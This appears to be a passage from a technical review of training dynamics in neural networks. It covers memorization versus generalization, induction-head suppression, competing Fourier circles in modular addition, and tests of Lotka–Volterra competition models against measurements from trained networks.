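m = 1/(1 + exp(−η))

η = γ·t^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data. ΔC is its additional complexity, which depends on the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The constants α and γ, and a third constant inside ΔC, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

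The first term of η is the evidence for memorizing. It grows more slowly than training time because loss is assumed to fall as a power of the amount of training. The second term is a preference for simple solutions, and it doesn't change during training. For example, if γ·ΔL = 0.1, α = 0.5 and ΔC = 10, then η = 0.1·√t − 10.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | η | Weight on memorizing | Weight on generalizing |
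|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 6,400 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14,400 | 12 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The weights cross when η = 0, which happens at:

t = (ΔC/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

In the example, doubling the difference in complexity delays the crossing from 10,000 to 40,000 steps. Adding training tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex, so the time to the crossing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If the two predictors become so similar that ΔL approaches zero, the crossing may never happen.

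This preference for simplicity is fixed in size, so the growing evidence eventually outweighs it. The preference therefore delays memorization but doesn't prevent it, whereas weight decay can determine which solution remains.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some combinations of training time and number of tasks from 11 training runs, then predicted the network's outputs for the others. They describe the predictions as almost perfect for both the fitted and the held-out combinations. They repeated the analysis for 72 sets of conditions that varied in network width, context length and task dimension. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn outputs. Agreement in classification averaged 0.92. These averages seem to include the fitted combinations, so they don't measure held-out prediction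 alone.

The formula was less accurate for very late crossings. With the largest numbers of urns, the network moved toward memorization more slowly than predicted. The tests also used sequences from the training tasks, so they do not measure how well the formula predicts outputs on new tasks.

Each predictor's score depends on its own loss and complexity, and the weights are connected only because each score is divided by the total. Nothing in the formula lets one predictor act on the other. In the table, the generalizing predictor's weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007 while its loss and complexity stay the same. The formula can therefore predict a change in behavior very well whether or not the generalizing circuit shrinks.

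### A weight that falls without weight decay

To study how the induction head forms, Gibson and colleagues reduced their transformer to four paths. The simplified network averages the paths' predictions, and the weights in this average are actual parameters that sum to one. The first path predicts that the last state will repeat. The second uses the first attention layer, the third uses the second attention layer, and the fourth uses both in succession. Each weight starts at ¼. The researchers trained the network with plain stochastic gradient descent and mention no weight decay.

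Before the attention layers have learned anything, the other three paths all predict the frequencies of the states in the context. Let w be the weight on repeating the last state, p that state's frequency, and q the probability that it really does repeat. The network gives repetition a probability of w + (1 − w)·p, and gives any other state 1 − w times its frequency. The average cross-entropy loss is then:

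L(w) = −q·log(w + (1 − w)·p) − (1 − q)·log(1 − w) + constant

Gradient descent changes w in proportion to:

−dL/dw = q·(1 − p)/(p + w·(1 − p)) − (1 − q)/(1 − w)

The first term, from transitions in which the state repeats, raises w, and the second, from all other transitions, lowers it. With ten equally common states and no special tendency to repeat, p and q are both 0.1. At w = ¼, the two terms are 0.28 and 1.20, so w falls. Near zero, the expression is approximately −9w, so w keeps falling toward zero, but more and more slowly. Gibson and colleagues average over all random chains and reach the same result. Their network computes its weights with a softmax, which changes the speed of the decline but not its direction.

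The guess is wrong on 90% of transitions, but that alone doesn't explain why its weight goes to zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weight:

w = (q − p)/(1 − p)

If the state repeated 30% of the time, the guess that it repeats would be wrong on 70% of transitions but would keep a weight of about 0.22. The guess loses all its weight here because the state repeats no more often than the state frequencies already predict. This is suppression through disagreement on the training data, acting on probabilities instead of logits. The example is limited because the network started with this guess instead of learning it.

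The same network also learns a fast solution first, predicting from state frequencies, and later replaces it with an induction head. The induction head uses the third path, which has all the weight in the ideal final solution. As the second path loses its weight, its prediction also changes, because it uses the same first-layer attention as the induction head. Once that attention is fully on the previous state, the second path can no longer output the state frequencies.

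Gibson and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits in the full transformer. If two circuits give the correct next state the probabilities A and B, and the network mixes them with a weight g, the combined probability is:

P = g·A + (1 − g)·B

The loss is −log P, so gradient descent changes g in proportion to (A − B)/P, which moves weight toward whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gradient that trains each circuit is also multiplied by that circuit's weight, g or 1 − g. At g = 0.9, the leading circuit's multiplier is nine times the other's. An early lead can therefore decide which circuit develops, even if the other would eventually have been better. The experiments with altered learning speeds support this explanation of why networks trained on few chains never form an induction head.

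The fixed total couples the circuits in this model, but a circuit with a mixing weight near zero receives almost no gradient in either direction. The network stops using the circuit without dismantling it. If the mixing weight later rose again, the circuit would still work.

### Different circuits, same weights

A fitted weight contains less information than a weight inside the network. In the earlier example, an input has two possible labels, f is the fast solution's logit for the right label, and s is the slow solution's logit for the wrong one. The output depends only on f − s. Suppose the ideal generalizing predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.95 and the ideal memorizing predictor gives it 0.01. The last column shows the weight a fit would assign to the generalizing predictor.

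| State of the network | f | s | Probability of the right label | Fitted weight on generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Fast solution outgrown | 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fast solution fully suppressed | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The fitted weight falls by the same amount whether the fast solution is intact or gone. The fit is exact in all three rows, although this network adds logits and never averages probabilities. A close fit therefore doesn't show that a network contains separate predictors and mixes their outputs.

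Allowing the weights to have any sum wouldn't solve the problem, because the weights in a perfect fit must sum to one anyway. The network's probabilities sum to one over the possible next states, and so do each algorithm's, so adding up both sides of the fit shows that the weights sum to one.

Park and colleagues' results on context length support the same point without any assumptions about logits. A single trained network relied on different algorithms for short and long contexts, with the same parameters. A predictor's weight can therefore fall without any change to the circuit that computes the predictor.

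The weights also don't show which circuit implements an algorithm. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position, which rules out an induction head. With an internal representation of about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of states, the network still went through all four kinds of behavior, including pair inference. It apparently stored the transition statistics in an average over the sequence and computed the prediction from that.

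### Evidence from inside the networks

Wurgaft and colleagues provide no circuit-level evidence of suppression, since their method deliberately predicts behavior without examining the network's weights.

Park and colleagues looked for the training chains in the network's neurons. They sampled rows from the chains' transition matrices and, for each row, found the neuron whose effect on the output matched it best. With 4 chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for new ones. With 64 chains, where pair inference appears and then fades, the figures were 0.11 and 0.13. The 64-chain case matters most here, and in it the neurons are only weak evidence that the network stores the training chains. They also show only that the slow solution grows, which leaves open what happens to the fast one.

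Park and colleagues' attention maps are more informative. In a version of the network with one head per layer, trained on 64 chains, the second layer at step 855 attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. By about step 110,000, its attention was again almost uniform. An induction head can't work with uniform attention, and this layer had no other head that could have replaced it. If a stronger attention pattern had outweighed the old one, the attention would probably have peaked in new places instead of flattening. This is good evidence that the fast solution was suppressed, although it comes from example maps, and the researchers leave causal tests to future work.

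Gibson and colleagues, who measured the same loss of induction-head attention across many networks, also ran causal tests. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and recorded how much the predictions changed. They found the pair-inference circuit in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the pair-retrieval circuit in another network trained on 32, too few for an induction head to form. The comparison shows how the two mechanisms differ, but it does not show what happened to the first when the second replaced it.

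Another experiment used a network trained on 128 chains, a number at which pair inference does appear first. After the network had switched to retrieval, the researchers recorded the second attention layer's output on one sequence and inserted it while the network processed another. The network then applied the first sequence's transition matrix to the second sequence's current state. An induction head's output would instead have carried predictions for the first sequence's current state. The layer was therefore mainly identifying the chain, though the experiment could have missed a weak remnant of the induction head.

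Weight decay alone probably did not remove the induction head. Gibson and colleagues' full transformer used it, but at their settings a weight that receives no gradient shrinks only about 2.7-fold over the run of a million steps. Competition for attention is a more likely cause. The second layer has only one head. Pair inference needs that head to focus on particular positions, while pair retrieval needs it to average over the whole sequence. As retrieval improves, the gradient should flatten the attention that the induction head depends on.

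## Ecological equations fitted to trained networks

The Lotka–Volterra equations in the two-equation model rest on simplifying assumptions, including that circuits change in strength but never in form. Few researchers have compared such equations with measurements from a training run. Ding and colleagues did so for the number representations in a modular-addition network, and Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, did so for networks that learn one image task after another. The results give the equations little support, though neither study quite tests two circuits competing in one run.

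### Which circles survive

Ding and colleagues' network adds numbers modulo 59. It represents each number by an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values, and passes the two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. In a trained network, the embeddings form circles. A circle of frequency k places the number n at an angle of 2πkn/59, and there are 29 different circles, because k and 59 − k give the same one. If E(n) is the embedding of n, the Fourier coefficient of frequency k is:

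F(k) = Σ exp(−2πi·k·n/59)·E(n), with the sum running over all 59 numbers

The signal of a frequency is the squared length of F(k). It is large if the embeddings contain a wide circle at that frequency and near zero if the circle has collapsed to a point.

Random starting embeddings contain all 29 frequencies in similar amounts. The researchers trained on 80% of the possible pairs for 30,000 steps, with cross-entropy, the AdamW optimizer and a weight decay of 0.5. Usually only three to five circles survived, and the signals of the other frequencies fell almost to zero.

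These circles all start together, and a losing circle may be a random pattern that the network never learned to use, so "fast" and "slow" don't describe them well. The experiment is therefore more useful as a test of the equations than as an example of transience.

Since 59 is prime, renumbering the inputs turns any circle into any other, so no frequency is better in principle. Which ones survive depends largely on the starting conditions. Ding and colleagues trained networks from ten starting embeddings, 50 times each, varying the other weights and the training set, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived. They also changed one frequency's initial signal directly, and that frequency nearly always survived when they made its signal much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker.

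Weight decay made all the signals fall at first, but frequencies whose signals fell less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the initial signal and its change at step 4 separated surviving from dead frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, always guessing "dead" is right 83–90% of the time, and the researchers don't mention balancing the two groups.

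The initial signal influences which solution survives. This conflicts with the two-equation model, in which starting values can't affect the outcome when the overlap is below 1. Something in this network must amplify small initial differences.

### Do the circles run out of room?

Ding and colleagues treat the embedding dimension as the resource that circles compete for. When the researchers raised it from 16 to 128, more circles survived. In another experiment, they froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers. Test loss was much lower when the embeddings had more than 59 dimensions. With at least 59 dimensions, 59 random embeddings can almost always be projected onto a plane so that they form a perfect circle at any chosen frequency, which is generally impossible with fewer dimensions.

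Weight norm is a more likely scarce resource than space, however. Each circle lies in a plane, so all 29 could fit into 58 dimensions without overlapping, and a lack of dimensions can't explain why most disappear from a 128-dimensional embedding. When the researchers trained without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, and fewer survived as they increased the decay. The network trained without decay didn't necessarily use every circle, though. It failed to generalize, and the random patterns may have remained because nothing removed them.

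Changing the embedding dimension also changes the starting conditions. In a random embedding with d dimensions, each frequency's signal typically differs from the average by a fraction 1/√d, which is 25% for 16 dimensions and 9% for 128. If small initial leads decide which frequencies survive, more frequencies have a similar chance in a larger embedding, whether or not they need the extra room. The number of survivors also rose with the modulus when the dimension stayed the same, which extra room can't explain.

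### Circles that need one another

The surviving circles also cooperate. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network could not do modular addition. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

The reason is that, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one when there is only a single frequency. If this network also scores answers by a cosine, one circle would need a maximum score of about 1,770 to put the right answer 10 logits ahead, which would take very large weights. Most other circles separate the same answers easily. The error that one circle leaves therefore strengthens an average other circle more than 100 times as much as it strengthens the first. The shared output here creates a need for several circles, whereas in gradient starvation it lets one solution hold back another.

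Three circles are typical but not necessary. The researchers first trained a network normally to find its two strongest final circles. They then restarted it with only the frequencies of those two circles in the embeddings, and it reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with two circles. With two randomly chosen frequencies, it learned with difficulty and ended with at least three circles. When they kept only the strongest frequency, other frequencies grew back and the network ended with four circles.

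These revivals are evidence against a strict Lotka–Volterra model of the signals, in which a population of exactly zero can never grow. The researchers had completely removed the other frequencies from the embeddings, but the later layers presumably still responded to those frequencies, which gave the embeddings a gradient toward restoring them. The derivation of the two-equation model treats each strength as a product of two weights that start equal, so both are zero or neither is. In this network, only one factor was zero.

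### Fitting the signals

To study how the circles interact, Ding and colleagues fitted equations to the changes in the signals over the first 1,000 steps. They left out later steps because by then the gradient on the embeddings was close to zero and weight decay dominated. The table compares the two models they fitted with the standard Lotka–Volterra form, where x(i) is the signal of frequency i.

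| Model | Rate of change of x(i) | Coefficients per frequency | A signal that starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra competition | x(i)·(g(i) − Σ a(i,j)·x(j)) | 30 | Stays at zero |
| General quadratic | Σ α(i,j)·x(j) + Σ β(i,j,k)·x(j)·x(k) | 464 | Can grow or become negative |
| Linear | Σ α(i,j)·x(j) + b(i) | 30 | Can grow or become negative |

The general quadratic model fitted the rates of change almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model explains) near 1. But when the researchers used the fitted equations to compute a whole trajectory, errors accumulated and the calculation soon became unstable. Predicting a trajectory is much harder than predicting the next small change from the measured signals, because no new measurement corrects the earlier errors.

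Ding and colleagues blame overfitting, which is plausible for a model with 464 coefficients per frequency and only 1,000 steps of data. The model is also much more general than the Lotka–Volterra equations, since it lets two frequencies jointly change a third, for example, even when the third has no signal. The Lotka–Volterra form has only 30 coefficients per frequency, the same number as the linear model, but they don't report fitting it. Their result is therefore evidence against an overly flexible quadratic model, not specifically against Lotka–Volterra competition.

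Ding and colleagues replaced the quadratic model with the linear one, which reproduced the trajectories well, even when they used the lasso to set most of the coefficients to zero. They concluded that some pairs of circles compete and others collaborate. Their institute, IAIFI, writes in a summary of the paper that the dynamics follow "the same equations ecologists use to model competing species". This is wrong, because the paper explicitly drops the quadratic terms those equations require.

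### Why the linear equation does not describe competition

In a competition model, growth is proportional to a population's size, so a rival has almost no effect on a population that has nearly vanished. In the linear equation, the effect of circle j on circle i is α(i,j)·x(j), however small circle i is. If circle i has vanished and a rival still affects it negatively, the equation makes its signal negative, which is impossible because the signal is a squared length.

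The linear equation also lacks the two-equation model's exclusion threshold, because zero is not a special value in it. As a coefficient changes, the final signal passes smoothly through zero and becomes negative.

A single linear equation also can't explain why the initial signal matters, because if its solutions settle at all, they settle at the same values from any start. Ding and colleagues fitted new coefficients to each run, so the coefficients describe that run but don't predict which circles will survive in the next.

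The good fit may largely reflect weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5, AdamW shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by 0.5% per step, and its squared size by about 1%. A circle without a gradient therefore obeys:

dx/dt = −0.01·x

This is a linear equation with no interactions. Over 1,000 steps it reduces the signal about 23,000-fold. Most of the 29 circles die, so a model in which each one decays independently might also do well, but the paper reports no such comparison. When most of the signals are falling together, it is also hard to infer which circles affect which others. Changing one circle and measuring the effect on the others would provide stronger evidence. The researchers made such changes but reported only how often the altered circle survived.

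### Selection without competition

Newer theoretical work suggests that the strongest frequencies could win without affecting the others. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks whose weights start very small. Each neuron initially responds to a mixture of frequencies and ends up with one. For each frequency in a neuron, let α be the size of its input wave, β the size of its output wave, and D the mismatch between their phases. With modulus p, the early equations are approximately:

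dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos(D)

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos(D)

Each frequency's equations contain no other frequency, so the frequencies grow independently, although He and colleagues call the process a competition. Growth accelerates with size, so a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose that two frequencies have perfectly aligned phases, with α = √2·β in both, and one starts 10% larger. By the time the larger one has grown 100-fold, the other has grown only tenfold and has been outgrown, since the larger is now 11 times its size.

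Weight decay then removes each neuron's weaker frequencies. When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2, this pruning took place even while the total weight norm was still rising. After about 10,000 steps the norm began to fall, and the remaining cleanup was very slow. A frequency pruned from one neuron can still dominate another. In a network with 512 neurons and modulus 23, trained on all the pairs, each of the 11 possible frequencies survived in at least one neuron.

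Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, include weight decay in the early equations and again find that each frequency evolves almost independently. If the input and output waves of a frequency have equal size x and aligned phases, their equations reduce to:

dx/dt = C·x² − λ·x

Here λ is the decay rate and C is a constant. A frequency grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks if it starts below. This would explain, without any interaction between circles, why stronger initial signals survive more often and why fewer circles survive under stronger decay.

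Wang and colleagues also trained networks on modular addition after giving 10% of the training examples random labels. Most neurons shrank toward zero, while a few grew and each concentrated on one frequency. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network generalized and retained the random labels. At 0.0005 it generalized but lost them, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

The earlier argument that a shrinking solution must be coupled to another applies to a solution that has already settled at its best strength. A circle that exists only by chance in the starting weights has not settled, so decay alone can remove it.

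Both theories assume that the weights are still so small that the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. Ding and colleagues' embeddings start much larger, with a standard deviation of 1, so the circles may affect each other from the beginning.

### Lotka–Volterra equations derived from theory

Neurons can compete when a network's weights start at ordinary sizes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, analyzed two-layer networks trained with squared loss and weight decay. The target is a sum of functions, each depending on a different direction of the input. When the initial weights are very small, each neuron grows almost independently, but at standard sizes the network's output is large enough from the start for the neurons to interact through their shared prediction error.

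The network first learns the target's average value, which roughly fixes its total squared weight norm. From then on, some neurons can grow only if others shrink. Norm moves first from irrelevant directions to relevant ones, then from neurons that point between the target directions to neurons aligned with one of them. The unaligned neurons lose norm, so they are suppressed rather than outgrown. Zhou and colleagues describe the equations as having a Lotka–Volterra structure. They prove the result for a slightly modified training procedure, and ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a network with 250 neurons. The experiment matched the theory in the order of the stages, but the researchers did not fit competition coefficients to the measurements.

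*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general derivation. Swapping two neurons in a layer, or two attention heads, leaves the network's output unchanged. The paper uses this symmetry and some smoothness conditions to show that many kinds of layer behave alike when their weights are close to zero. If the data also have a suitable structure, training follows a generalized Lotka–Volterra equation in which the populations are the strengths of separate patterns in the weights. These patterns switch on one after another, with longer gaps when the starting weights are smaller.

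Ziyin and colleagues confirmed their predictions about sudden learning and the shape of the loss curve in several architectures. However, their approximation omits the weights that determine where an attention head attends, because these appear only in higher-order terms. The approximated head averages its inputs, so the equation can't describe an induction head or the competition over attention in Singh and colleagues' image-labelling network.

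The clearest exact correspondence concerns a simpler learning system, the support vector machine of Howell and colleagues. Each training point i has a label t(i) of +1 or −1 and a population a(i), its weight in the classifier. With one letter changed, the equation is:

da(i)/dt = a(i)·(1 + h·t(i) − Σ t(i)·t(j)·K(i,j)·a(j))

K(i,j) measures the similarity of two points, and h is a shared quantity that keeps the two classes in balance. Points of the same class compete, and points with opposite labels help each other if K is positive. The surviving points are the support vectors, which lie nearest the boundary and alone determine the classifier.

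Howell and colleagues also used this to build a classifier that receives its training points one at a time and keeps a new point only if its population would grow from a tiny initial size. It distinguished two handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for an ordinary support vector machine. It makes occasional errors because a point it discarded might have survived after later points arrived.

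The correspondence is exact because the researchers constructed an equation whose steady state solves the classifier's optimization problem. This result shows that a learning problem can have an ecological solution, but not that a neural network trained by gradient descent follows the same path.

### A test on successive image tasks

Dipu and colleagues tested Lotka–Volterra equations more strictly, on catastrophic forgetting. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to distinguish two classes of image, then trained it on another pair of classes. They used five such tasks, which gave 20 ordered combinations of two. In the main experiment, learning the second task lowered accuracy on the first by 16 to 41 percentage points, depending on the combination.

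They treated the network's internal features as competing species and estimated the competition coefficients from Jacobians, which measure how the network responds to small changes. They then kept these coefficients fixed and used Lotka–Volterra equations to predict held-out parts of the training run. They compared the predictions with those of two baselines, a model with constant growth rates and a version with shuffled coefficients.

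The Lotka–Volterra equations did not beat the baselines in any of the 60 transitions between tasks. Their median R² on the held-out data was −29.2, so the squared errors were about 30 times as large as from always predicting the average. Poor estimates of the coefficients could explain this, so the researchers also fitted the equations within short time windows. The coefficients were not stable in any of the 330 windows.

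The unstable coefficients are the more serious problem, because a Lotka–Volterra model is useful only if its coefficients stay roughly constant for a while. They would not have done so in Singh and colleagues' image-labelling network either. The slow solution first helped the fast one to form and later displaced it, so a competition coefficient would have had to change sign during training.

A simpler score, computed before the second task begins, did predict forgetting. Dipu and colleagues froze the network after the first task and trained a small classifier on its features to solve the second. If this classifier's error is e, and its error with shuffled labels is s, the compatibility score is:

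ρ = 1 − √(e/s)

A higher score means the existing features already suit the new task. Across the 20 combinations, the score had a correlation of −0.789 with later forgetting. When the researchers predicted forgetting for each combination from the other 19, the average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for predicting the mean.

This evidence comes from only five tasks, and one test that reassigned the task labels gave a p-value of 0.067. On a 100-class data set split into tasks of ten classes each, the correlation was −0.38, −0.18 or +0.05, depending on how the researchers divided the classes. They attribute the weaker results to a narrow range of compatibility scores. The score contains no equation for how features interact over time, so its success does not support the Lotka–Volterra model.

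Learning tasks in sequence also differs from learning two solutions to one task. After the switch, the network no longer sees examples of the first task, so no residual error maintains what it learned from them. When two circuits learn from the same examples, any weakening of one that raises the loss immediately creates a gradient that can restore it. Dipu and colleagues also gave each task its own output layer, so the tasks are not coupled through a shared output and interfere mainly through the weights they both use.

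Their result is therefore strong evidence against treating individual features as species with fixed competition coefficients, but only weak evidence about two circuits in a single run. A closer test would track two solutions that researchers can already separate, such as the memorized and general parts of Nanda and colleagues' network. It would compare a two-population version of the 30-coefficient Lotka–Volterra model with a baseline in which each solution grows or decays independently.
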